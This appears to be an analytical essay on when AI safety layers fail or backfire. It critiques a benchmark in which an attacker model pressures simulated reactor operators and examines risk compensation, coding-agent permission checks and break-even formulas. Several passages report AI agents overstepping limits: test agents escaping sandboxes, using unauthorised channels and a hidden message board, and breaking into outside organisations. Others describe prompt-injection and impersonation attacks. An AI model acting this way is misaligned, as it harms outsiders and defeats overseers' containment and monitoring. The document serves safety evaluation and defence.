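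The simulation is well ahead of current practice. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes an assistant, now available across American nuclear plants, that helps staff navigate huge collections of documents. Some people want AI to do much more, and 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports on talks at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium that described AI running the plants. In South Korea, Kim, Baek and colleagues are already working on how to check a language model's actions before they reach a reactor (*Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System*, 2026).

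### The simulated plant

Five agents, all running the same model, staff the NRT-Bench control room. The simulator tracks 14 quantities, such as coolant pressure and temperature, and uses them to determine the state of six critical safety functions. These include controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core and keeping radioactivity contained. If the plant loses any one of these functions, the attack succeeds and the session ends. This measure is better than most because it doesn't rely on a language model to judge whether a transcript looks harmful.

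The attacker is another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It sends messages to the control room through four channels for up to ten turns and gets some feedback after each turn. It may pose as the plant manager, claim an emergency, or work up from small requests to dangerous ones.

The ten optional layers include limits on who may order which actions, a requirement that two people agree on major actions, a requirement to cite a written procedure, and a cap on messages from each sender. The tenth layer is just a setting that turns on the other nine. The researchers could also add a safety adviser, an agent that runs on the same model as the operators. One of the nine layers gives the adviser a veto, so that layer has no effect when the adviser is absent.

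Even with the optional layers off, a fixed set of rules classifies every proposed action and forbids some outright, such as bypassing a safety system, and a simulated human approver stays in place. Some of the optional layers forbid the same actions, which limits how much protection they can add.

### Switching on all ten layers

The researchers first tested two fairly small commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The plant started out either running normally at full power or about to develop a small coolant leak. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Each percentage is based on about 72 sessions.

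| Starting state | Adviser | GPT-5.4-mini, layers off → on | Change (points) | Claude Haiku 4.5, layers off → on | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | 18.1% → 1.4% | −16.7 | 33.3% → 43.1% | +9.8 |
| Normal | No | 26.4% → 20.8% | −5.6 | 38.2% → 33.3% | −4.9 |
| Leak | Yes | 40.3% → 29.2% | −11.1 | 33.3% → 33.3% | 0 |
| Leak | No | 23.6% → 29.2% | +5.6 | 40.8% → 44.4% | +3.6 |
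| All four | | 27.1% → 20.2% | −6.9 | 36.4% → 38.5% | +2.1 |

The researchers conclude that whether the layers help or hurt depends on the model, not the configuration. Their table contradicts this, since each model did better with the layers in some conditions and worse in others. The text also attributes GPT-5.4-mini's 11.1-point improvement to the leak without an adviser, but the table lists it under the leak with one. GPT-5.4-mini actually did 5.6 points worse in the leak without an adviser, so the error hides the only condition in which the layers seemed to harm a model they otherwise helped.

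### Whether the layers raised the risk

The largest increase for Claude, from 33.3 to 43.1 percent, is a rise from 24 successful attacks to 31. If the layers had no effect, a difference of at least seven sessions would occur by chance in about a quarter of comparisons like this one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 25.

Pooling all four conditions gives a more precise but smaller estimate. Claude's average rise is 2.1 points, with an interval from roughly −6 to +10. These data are consistent with the layers having helped Claude slightly, done nothing or made it somewhat worse.

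The benefit to GPT-5.4-mini is only slightly better supported. Successful attacks fell from 78 to 58 in 288 sessions, a drop near the limit of what chance could produce. One condition, normal operation with an adviser, accounted for 12 of the 20 prevented attacks.

The two models also differ most in that condition. GPT-5.4-mini improved by 16.7 points, while Claude got 9.8 points worse. If the layers had the same effect on both models, a gap this wide would appear by chance only about once in 200 tries, so it is worth taking seriously. However, the researchers singled out this condition after seeing all the results. Averaged over the four conditions, the gap is 9 points, and one that large would appear by chance about once in 11 tries.

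These calculations treat every session as independent, which is only roughly true because each group of 72 sessions consisted of 36 attack plans tried twice. The researchers ran each model with only one random seed, and they say the largest effects need to be repeated with other seeds.

The two models also faced different attacks. The paper calls the set of attacks identical in this condition, but explains elsewhere that the attacker wrote new messages for each model, so some of the difference in results may be due to the attacker's luck. A good part of the thirtyfold gap that the paper emphasizes, between 1.4 and 43.1 percent, existed before anyone switched the layers on, when Claude was already losing almost twice as often.

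Another claim of a harmful safety layer rests on even less evidence. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, hid malicious instructions in the descriptions of tools that agents use, then added a filter based on Llama Guard. The filter lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 99.7 to 84.4 percent. The rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98.0 to 99.8 percent, which they call alarming. With 160 runs per model, that is a difference of about three runs, and the attack already succeeded nearly every time without the filter. The result shows only that the filter failed to help Gemini.

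The more modest idea that a layer's benefit depends on the model behind it has some independent support. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) tested extra instructions as a defence. Against attacks that used a fictional setting, the instructions slightly improved the scores of all four versions of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and slightly worsened those of all four versions of a small Llama model. Against a different attack, they clearly worsened the scores of two of the same Gemma versions, so testing the defence on one model and one attack would have revealed little about its effect on other models or attacks.

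### Two proposed explanations

NRT-Bench suggests that its layers work only when the operators write in a form the layers can recognise, such as an explicit request for an action or a citation of a procedure. The paper suggests that Claude more often put harmful decisions into ordinary prose, which the layers didn't process. This is plausible, and any developer who moves a set of checks from one model to another should look for it. But it would explain only why the layers failed to help Claude, since a check that never takes effect neither raises nor lowers the risk.

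Their other explanation could account for an increase. In the logs, the adviser running on Claude approved many requests from attackers posing as authority figures, while the adviser running on GPT-5.4-mini vetoed the same requests. If the operators treat the adviser's approval as a reason to go ahead, an easily fooled adviser is worse than none. An adviser running on the same model as the operators is also likely to be fooled by the same message that fooled them, which would be a common-mode failure.

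The results for the adviser as a whole don't fit this story well, as the changes when the researchers added it show.

| Starting state | Optional layers | Change for GPT-5.4-mini (points) | Change for Claude Haiku 4.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Off | −8.3 | −4.9 |
| Normal | On | −19.4 | +9.8 |
| Leak | Off | +16.7 | −7.5 |
| Leak | On | 0 | −11.1 |
| Average | | −2.8 | −3.4 |

Attacks on Claude succeeded less often with the adviser than without it in three of the four conditions, and on average the adviser helped Claude at least as much as it helped GPT-5.4-mini. The exception was the same group of 72 sessions that produced the worst result for the layers, so both of the paper's main claims about safeguards backfiring on Claude depend on one unusually bad group. The largest increase in either table was for GPT-5.4-mini, which during a leak lost the plant 29 times with an adviser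 and 17 times without one. With so many comparisons, that increase could also be due to chance.

Sharing a model can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4-mini also played both the adviser and the operators, and its adviser still vetoed the requests. The obvious experiment is to give Claude's operators an adviser that runs on GPT-5.4-mini, and the reverse, but the researchers used one model for every part in each run.

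The grid also can't show which layers produced the results, because the researchers turned them all on or off together. *ChannelGuard* (2026), a study of defences for groups of agents, argues that evaluations should report which layer stopped an attack. Doing that in the control room would mean switching the layers on one at a time, which would show whether GPT-5.4-mini's good result came from the whole stack or, as seems quite possible, from the one layer that gives the adviser a veto.

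### The same 149 attacks on four models

To compare models fairly, the researchers recorded 149 attack sessions and sent the same messages to four models, adding the open-weight models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. The attacks succeeded 17 times against GPT-5.4-mini, 13 against Claude, 18 against Gemma and 17 against Qwen, for success rates between 8.7 and 12.1 percent.

Claude, much the weaker of the two commercial models in the first experiment, now had the best record of the four. The choice of sessions may partly explain this. The researchers kept only sessions with at least three turns from the attacker, although they say that nearly all successful attacks succeed within three turns, so the rule probably removed many of the quickest successes. A recorded attacker also can't adapt to a new model's replies. A ranking that changes this much between two experiments on the same benchmark is a poor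 basis for choosing a model.

Fifty of the 149 sessions defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four. The paper describes the failures as almost disjoint, meaning that the models hardly ever fail on the same attacks. But models that each fail about a tenth of the time will rarely all fail together, even if their failures are independent. The last column below shows what independent failures at these rates would produce.

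| Models defeated by a session | Sessions observed | Sessions expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 94 |
| One | 37 | 46 |
| Two | 11 | 8 |
| Three | 2 | 0.7 |
| Four | 0 | 0.02 |

The models failed together slightly more often than they would if their failures were independent, but the difference could be due to chance. Their failures therefore look close to independent, which is encouraging for combining models. The LLM judges in the previous section, by contrast, tended to miss the same dangerous actions.

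The small overlap among the four models may partly reflect randomness, however. The researchers ran each session once per model. If a model that fails against an attack would often survive it on a second run, then two runs of a single model might also show little overlap, and differences among the four models would explain less of the result. Repeating the sessions on the same model would settle this.

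The replay also allows a second, rougher comparison of sessions with and without the layers. In the three conditions where this is possible, attacks on Gemma succeeded in 9 of 59 sessions without the layers and 7 of 73 with them. Attacks on Qwen succeeded in 4 of 59 without them and 10 of 73 with them. Again, one model seems to do better with the layers and the other worse, but the numbers are tiny, and the recorded attacks differed between the two setups.

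### A panel with a unanimous veto

Since no session defeated all four models, the researchers propose a panel that allows an action only if every member approves it. They calculate that such a panel would have cut the attack success rate to zero on these sessions, which they reasonably call an upper bound on what a panel could do.

Each of the four models ran its own control room from start to finish, never as part of a panel. A model that kept its plant safe may never have seen the action that ruined another model's plant, and the sessions don't show whether it would have vetoed that action after watching another model argue for it. The attackers were also trying to fool one model at a time, whereas someone facing a panel would look for messages that work on all four. Even without these limitations, zero successes in 149 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to 2 percent.

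The panel would also block more legitimate work, but NRT-Bench can't measure how much because every session was an attack. If each of the four models independently vetoed 1 percent of harmless actions, the panel would stop 3.9 percent of them. At those rates, a single model would interrupt 18 percent of attempts at a harmless 20-step procedure, and the panel would interrupt 55 percent.

Designers of reactor protection systems have long dealt with this problem. A system that shuts down whenever any sensor detects danger will shut down too often, and one that requires every sensor to agree may not shut down at all. A common compromise is to install four channels and shut down when at least two detect danger, so that one faulty channel can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. A panel of models could use the same rule. The next table applies it to the 149 sessions, with the optimistic assumption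 that every model that survived an attack would have vetoed it.

| Vetoes needed to block an action | Successful attacks, out of 149 | Harmless actions blocked, at 1% wrong vetoes per model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 3.9% |
| Two | 2 | 0.06% |
| Three | 13 | 0.0004% |

Requiring two vetoes would let through two attacks and remove nearly all the wrong blocks. Real models probably block some of the same harmless actions, so a one-veto rule would cause somewhat fewer wrong blocks than it appears to, and a two-veto rule would cause more. Even so, letting a single veto block an action looks like a poor choice unless a successful attack is vastly worse than an interruption.

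In a control room, an interruption can be dangerous. When the simulated plant springs a leak, the operators are supposed to authorise emergency cooling water, and a panel that wrongly vetoed this would help cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Attackers who only want to stop the work would also need to provoke a veto from just one of the four models. The researchers mention that a working panel would also have to deal with delay, expense and disagreements.

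### A safety response that opened a route for attackers

NRT-Bench leaves it uncertain whether the layers did any harm. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a much clearer mechanism in a simulated chemical plant, where no language model is in control. Security analysts usually model how an intruder could get from a company's office network to its industrial equipment and cause a fault, but they stop at the staff's response. *Safety Graph* also models what happens after staff begin a safety procedure, because the procedure changes the state of the plant.

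The researchers described the intruder's possible steps, 32 possible faults and about 190 safety measures in a common logical form, listing the conditions each one needs and creates. A planning program then searched for any sequence that led from a foothold in the office network to a rupture of the reactor. With only the attacks and faults in the model, the program found a way to cause a minor fault but not a rupture. When the researchers added the safety responses, it found a complete route to a rupture.

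A sensible precaution provided the missing link. After a sensor fault, the procedure requires staff to inspect the control program by connecting a computer that is normally off the network. While it is connected, an intruder who is already inside can reach it and use it to cause much more serious faults. The staff did nothing wrong, and the inspection could still appear to end in a normal recovery. Perrow thought safety devices would create this kind of unplanned connection.

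The planner can find only routes that use the attacks and faults the researchers listed, so finding none doesn't prove that none exists, and a route it does find may be very unlikely in practice. Podder and colleagues replayed each step on a test bench of virtual machines connected to the simulated plant, which confirms that the sequence can work there. They didn't estimate how often a real plant would be exposed in this way, or compare that danger with the accidents that the inspection prevents.

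In the model, either skipping the inspection or isolating the computer during it closed the route. But staff who skipped the inspection would lose a chance to discover that somebody had tampered with the controls.

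## Risk compensation: whether guardrails lead developers to take more risk

Even a safety layer that works as designed can lose some of its benefit if its owners take more risk because they trust it. Researchers have tested this effect, called risk compensation, most thoroughly on drivers.

### Seat belts and careless driving

In 1968 the US government issued 29 car safety standards for features such as seat belts. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, the economist Sam Peltzman thought drivers would trade some of the added safety for "driving intensity". A driver who feels safer might go faster, for example. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found evidence of "some increase in driver risk-taking" after the rules came in. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises Peltzman's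 best-known conclusion as a full offset, in which added deaths outside cars cancelled out the lives saved inside them.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in 1982 with a theory called risk homeostasis. He proposed that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behavior to stay near it, as a thermostat holds a room at one temperature. If he is right, safety equipment can't lower the injury rate for long unless people also become willing to accept less risk. In Peltzman's theory, by contrast, drivers weigh drawbacks against benefits, so they might offset only part of the added safety.

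Later studies mostly found a partial offset or none. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests of car safety policies had found some offsetting behaviour, but had used aggregate data. Such data can't show whether a particular driver became less careful after putting on a belt.

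Seat-belt laws provide a better test because American states adopted them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belt use reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than the government's road safety agency had estimated, and found no significant support for compensation. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended their data to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside vehicles by 5 to 9 percent. In most of the analyses, deaths of pedestrians and cyclists did not rise, as they should have if belted drivers had become reckless. But when Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, deaths outside vehicles rose in several analyses after states strengthened an existing law, so some compensation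 remains possible.

Risk compensation may still cancel out a safety improvement entirely in unusual conditions. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One racing from 1963 to 1973 and estimated that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, which left the number of driver casualties unchanged.

James Hedlund reviewed this research in 2000 and concluded that compensation occurs in some settings but not others. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) lists the four factors he identified: how visible the safety measure is, how much effect people think it has, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation.

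Judged by these conditions, an AI company is more like a racing driver than a commuter, because it builds and tests its own safety layers, competes with other companies, and decides when to release a model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also applies the seat-belt argument to AI. This is reason to check whether AI developers take more risk when they have guardrails, but it doesn't show that they do.

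### How much extra risk cancels a guard

Let s be the share of harm that a guard stops, and let x be the factor by which exposure grows after the developer adds it. Exposure here means the harm that would occur without the guard, so it grows if dangerous attempts become more frequent or more damaging. The harm that remains, compared with the harm before the developer added the guard, is

x(1 − s)

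The guard's benefit disappears when this equals 1, which happens at

x = 1 / (1 − s)

A guard that stops 80 percent of harm is therefore cancelled only if exposure grows fivefold.

| Share of harm the guard stops | Growth in exposure that cancels the benefit | Harm if exposure doubles, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 160% |
| 50% | 2 times | 100% |
| 80% | 5 times | 40% |
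| 95% | 20 times | 10% |
| 99% | 100 times | 2% |

If a developer doubles exposure to risk because a guardrail prevents 80 percent of the harm, that is risk compensation, but total harm still falls by 60 percent. The extra activity may also have benefits, since a driver who speeds up arrives sooner and a developer who takes more risk ships a more useful product. But other people may suffer the harm, as pedestrians do when drivers speed.

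The rule works only if s is the share of harm the guard itself prevents. If the main model would have refused most of the blocked requests anyway, a guard that appears to stop 80 percent of harm might prevent only 20 percent, and a 25 percent rise in exposure would cancel that benefit. s also depends on how much misuse the guard covers. If cyberattacks account for half of all harm, a guard that stops 80 percent of them but no other misuse prevents only 40 percent of the total. A two-thirds rise in exposure across all kinds of misuse would then cancel the benefit.

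### What compensation by a developer would look like

An AI developer could take more risk in several ways after adding a safety layer. In each case, an investigator would need to know whether the developer took the extra risk because of the safety layer, since competition might have led to the same decision without it, and whether the extra risk outweighed the protection.

| What the developer does | Evidence of harmful compensation | Evidence of a justified use of better protection |
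|---|---|---|
| Releases a more capable model | Serious misuse rises after the release | Serious misuse stays level or falls, although the model can do more |
| Trains the model itself less thoroughly | With the outer layers off, newer models attempt more harmful actions than older ones | With the outer layers off, newer models attempt no more than older ones |
| Gives agents more permissions | Agents do more damage in total | Agents do less damage in total, even with wider permissions |
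| Has people review less | People stop catching errors that the layer misses | The layer catches nearly everything that people used to catch |

### Releasing a more capable model

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 meets part of the test. Because Fable 5 had classifiers, the company gave the public access to a kind of model it had earlier restricted to selected partners.

Such a release needs very effective classifiers to meet the break-even rule. Suppose a restricted model has 1,000 users and a public one has 1 million. If the same share of each group wants to misuse it, the classifiers must stop 99.9 percent of the harm to keep the total from rising. In practice they would have to do even better, because vetted partners are less likely to misuse a model than strangers are. The public release therefore probably created more total risk of misuse than a restricted one would have.

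The release could still be justified if the remaining risk was small and the public benefit large. Judging that would require counts of serious misuse for both Fable 5 and the models people would otherwise have used. Anthropic's tests counted jailbreaks. This measures how hard the classifiers are to beat, but not how much harm followed. The company took the opposite approach with Mythos 5, lifting some safeguards but limiting access to approved partners.

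*AI Safety* (2024) presents a philosophical argument that protection can be dangerous even if nobody becomes careless. It compares an AI system to a climber who uses chalk for a better grip. Without chalk she slips near the ground and is unhurt, but with it she climbs high enough for a fall to kill her. Similarly, if an AI system keeps growing more powerful, a safety measure that postpones its first failure will make that failure worse.

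The paper presents this conclusion as conditional on its assumptions. The conclusion follows only if the failure is inevitable. A safeguard that prevents the failure altogether, or gives developers time to build a better one, would not have this effect. Even so, basing release decisions on a safeguard's record so far is risky, because success on weaker models may encourage a company to keep scaling up until the safeguard fails on a model that can do much more damage.

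### Training the model itself less thoroughly

A developer who expects an outer layer to catch harmful actions has less reason to spend money on training the model to avoid them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a related problem as a game in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a company builds a general-purpose model, and specialists adapt it for particular uses. In the game, a weak standard that applies only to the specialists can backfire, while suitable standards for both the company and the specialists can improve safety and performance. The result is theoretical and doesn't draw on data about companies, but it suggests that requiring safety only from whoever adds the last layer may not be enough.

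Weaker training would lead a model to attempt more violations, which Yu and colleagues counted separately from completed ones. A developer could detect this by giving each new model the same tasks with all outer layers off. A steady rise in attempts after the developer adopted an outer guard would be good evidence of risk compensation, though training changes made for other reasons could also cause the rise.

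The tasks would have to vary, because a model can do well on one test and badly on another. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) tried to make Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B carry out attacks through an agent's tools. All three refused every time, with or without his safety layer. Yu and colleagues had found that Llama 3.1 attempted violations in most runs, but their tasks involved a bank's transfer limit rather than an obvious attack. A developer who tested only obvious attacks could miss a decline in how carefully a model follows ordinary rules.

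Fokou thinks the perfect refusals could make people complacent. A developer might credit safety instructions in the prompt for refusals that come from the model's training, then switch to a model with weaker training. In a brief test, Qwen 2.5 3B, a much smaller model, complied with harmful requests.

### Replacing human approval in coding agents

Claude Code used to ask users by default to approve every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most subscription plans have used an automatic check instead. Anthropic announced in October that most of its Claude apps would make the same change. Taking people out of these decisions looks like risk compensation, but how much protection is lost depends on how carefully users had been reviewing the requests.

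Users had not been reviewing permission prompts very carefully. Anthropic reports that they approved 97 percent of these prompts, although they rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. In the company's study of paid testers, described earlier, people stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

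Anthropic also published the overlap between the testers' decisions and the automatic check's, so readers can work out what human review would have added.

| | Person stopped the command | Person approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Using both people and the automatic check would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only 6 more than the check alone. Replacing people with the check reduced the number that got through from 910 to 116. By the break-even rule, agents would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel that improvement.

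The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous. People might do better relative to the check when a command looks routine but would ruin their particular project.

Exposure grew, though the figures don't show by how much. Anthropic says users of the automatic mode on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. If dangerous commands also grew by 25 percent, harm would still fall by 84 percent. But pull requests are a poor measure of exposure. Anthropic also promotes the mode for leaving an agent running for hours, and one customer, Nuro, runs research agents overnight. An unattended agent can build on a mistake for hours before anyone notices.

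Data from real sessions also favour the automatic check, but they are incomplete. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in automatic mode. Anthropic doesn't report what share of each kind of session the system flagged. If it flagged automatic sessions about 2.6 times as often, the overall rates would be equal. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

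One result could encourage misplaced trust in the check. Trajectory Labs, which tested the products for Anthropic, made 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded against the three Claude models running in automatic mode. With permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time, on average, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection in this test. The check in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, made a larger difference, reducing successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19 to 5.8 percent, although the user was still less safe overall than with Claude.

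On the available evidence, the automatic check protects the average user better than routine approvals did, so ending those approvals was justified. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A study of risk compensation would need to find out whether users follow that advice once they are used to the automatic check.

### Tests run with safeguards switched off

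Developers sometimes switch off inner safeguards because they trust an outer one. OpenAI did this in the tests that led to the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company was measuring the models' underlying ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI ran them with some safeguards disabled, in a sandbox meant to be separate from the internet and the company's own infrastructure. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also from OpenAI, the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and reached other organisations' systems.

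OpenAI would hardly have run these models on the open internet with the same safeguards off, so the sandbox probably made turning them off seem acceptable, which fits the definition of risk compensation. Turning off the inner layers also concentrated the risk, because one failure of the sandbox could then expose everyone outside it. Two independent firms published reports alongside OpenAI's (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). One of them, the evaluation organisation METR, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

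The usual defence of such tests, and a good one, is that safeguards hide what a model can do. A developer who tests only the guarded model learns how well the guard works, but may not learn what an attacker could do after getting past it. The independent testers who received Opus 4.8's answers while trying to evaluate Fable 5 had the same problem. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI regularly tests models without the classifiers that block risky cyber requests, to measure the models' maximum ability.

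But this argument justifies removing only the layers that would change the result. The same article reports that OpenAI had also disabled monitoring meant to catch an agent acting outside its sandbox. Such monitoring needn't affect how well an agent performs inside the sandbox, so OpenAI could have kept it on and still measured the model's ability. OpenAI could also have simplified the isolation. The agents got out through a flaw in software that supplied the sandbox with code packages, and the sandbox might not have needed a connection to that software if the necessary packages had been loaded beforehand.

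At least one monitoring tool was working. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. If they did so because they trusted the isolation, this was a harmful case of risk compensation, but they may have misunderstood the alert.

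On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. The isolation failed, but that doesn't show that Anthropic's staff took more risk because they trusted it, so this case is weaker evidence of risk compensation than OpenAI's.

We can't estimate how often such tests go wrong from the two companies' incidents, since many other tests presumably ended without a breach. But the incidents do show that a test can harm outsiders. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's test and had no say in which safeguards were on, much like a pedestrian hit by a driver who felt safe wearing a seat belt.

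### Decisions to hold models back

OpenAI has also gone without access to a model for a time to reduce its own risk. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests, improved the model's training, monitored whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control.

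In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and later said it had restarted that run on 28 August.

The clearest counterexample to risk compensation came in September, when OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If this account of its motives is right, OpenAI treated the model's own behaviour as a reason to wait, whereas a company that saw outer layers as a substitute for a well-behaved model could have added another monitor and released it.

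These decisions are consistent with Wilde's theory, which predicts that people become more careful when they notice more risk. OpenAI acted after its models had misbehaved. The theory would face a harder test if a company improved its safeguards during a period without incidents. If the company then kept its release schedule and permissions unchanged, it would be choosing to keep the added safety rather than take more risk.

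OpenAI has also written that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose, should cover training, containment and monitoring together. A company that followed this rule could not approve a test based on its sandbox alone. But a combined case lets developers argue that strong monitoring makes up for weak training. Preventing this would require a minimum standard for each layer and an estimate of what happens if the strongest layer fails.

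### Users who switch a layer off

People may also respond to a safety layer by disabling it. Fokou argues that users stop trusting an agent's guard when it blocks too much legitimate work, which motivates them to turn it off. He compares such a guard to the overly aggressive antivirus programs of the past but gives no data on how many people turn guards off.

His own tests show how large the temptation could be. Parallax checks an agent's actions with fixed rules, a trained classifier, an LLM judge and, in doubtful cases, a person. At its strictest setting, it blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of 50 legitimate actions. Most of the wrong blocks came from the classifier, which was trained to recognise prompt injections in text and wrongly flagged ordinary files and emails. The default setting skips the classifier for seven kinds of action and sends them straight to the judge. With this setting,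 Parallax blocked 277 of the attacks and none of the legitimate actions, but because only 50 legitimate actions were tested, the true rate of wrong blocks could still be almost 6 percent.

If switching the layer off leaves a user with no protection, the strict setting is better overall only if fewer than about 1.1 percent of its users do so, because the default setting misses about that share of attacks. This assumes that nobody disables the default setting and that everyone faces the same attacks, but it shows that a few frustrated users could cancel the benefit of a stricter layer.

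Anthropic's figures show that users do abandon safeguards on a large scale. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let at least some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed almost anything. Those users were avoiding approval requests rather than wrongly blocked actions, so the figures support Fokou's general point but don't test his claim about false positives.

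The automatic check added a safeguard for people who had already disabled prompts and stopped reviewing commands. Anthropic says its customer Gusto adopted the check because constant prompts were pushing engineers to bypass checks entirely. In automatic mode, Claude Code ignores rules that would let almost any command skip the check. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the computing the check uses, which removed one reason to turn it off.

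The new check can also slow users down. About 10 percent of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful, but doesn't say how many of the blocks were correct. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, so too many wrong blocks would return decisions to people who approve nearly everything.

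### Measuring the effect directly

No published survey or experiment appears to measure whether AI developers take more risk after they adopt guardrails. Anthropic's study compared how well people and a classifier spotted dangerous commands, but it didn't examine whether people gave the agent riskier work once the classifier was on. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* tested for risk compensation by adding to some prompts a new rule that made a choice safer. But its subjects were language models, so the results can't show how developers behave.

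Researchers could randomly assign teams to use agents with or without an automatic check. They would record the permissions each team granted, how long its agents ran unattended, and how many harmful actions the agents attempted and completed. If agents with the check attempted more harmful actions but completed fewer, the extra risk their teams took would have offset only part of the check's protection.

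Researchers could adapt an easier method from the seat-belt studies. On 14 August, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most subscribers but left it optional for Enterprise customers for a time, much as some states adopted belt laws before others. Researchers with access to the usage data could compare how permissions and unattended running times changed in the two groups after that date. They would have to allow for differences between the groups, since companies on Enterprise plans have administrators who set rules for everyone.

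## Calculating when another layer lowers net safety

The break-even rule covers only risk compensation. A layer can also backfire by blocking things it shouldn't or through its own failures, and a developer can put all three effects into one inequality.

### The inequality

Before the developer adds a layer, the expected harm per request is

h · M · H

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, M is the share of those that the existing safeguards miss, and H is the average harm done by a miss. Afterwards it is

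x · h · M · (1 − c) · H + (1 − h) · f · B + V

Here c is the share of current misses that the new layer catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it newly blocks. B is the average loss of safety from a wrong block. V is the harm per request from failures the layer introduces, and x is the growth in exposure. The new layer lowers net safety if the second expression exceeds the first.

B covers only harm to safety, and most wrong blocks cause none. A student who has to ask another model loses a minute, while a hospital administrator who can't find out how a malicious script restarts may lose patient records. If one wrong block in 1,000 delays a response to a break-in and causes 2,000 units of harm, and the rest cause none, B is 2. Inconvenience, computing costs and lost sales also matter, but they should be counted separately. A company that included lost sales in B could present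 a commercial decision to remove a layer as a safety improvement.

If exposure doesn't grow and the layer adds no new failures, it improves safety when

H / B > (1 − h) · f / (h · M · c)

The right-hand side is the number of wrong blocks the layer causes for each miss it prevents. The layer is worth having if one miss does more harm than that many wrong blocks.

### Adding a second judge or a rule layer

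This example assumes that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, each missed harmful request does 10,000 units of harm, any new layer wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests, x is 1 and V is 0. The miss rates come from Yang, whose judge missed 10.5 percent of dangerous actions by itself. The expected harm with that judge alone is 0.0001 × 0.105 × 10,000, or 0.105 units per request.

With a second judge, the joint miss rate is 5.2 percent and the expected harm is about 0.052 + 0.01B. The second judge improves safety only if a wrong block causes less than about 5.3 units of harm. With a rule layer instead, the joint miss rate is about 1.3 percent, and the limit rises to about 9.2 units. If a wrong block caused 7 units of harm, the second judge would make the system less safe than one judge alone, but the rule layer would make it safer.

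The second judge wrongly blocks about 1,900 harmless requests for each miss it prevents, and the rule layer about 1,100.

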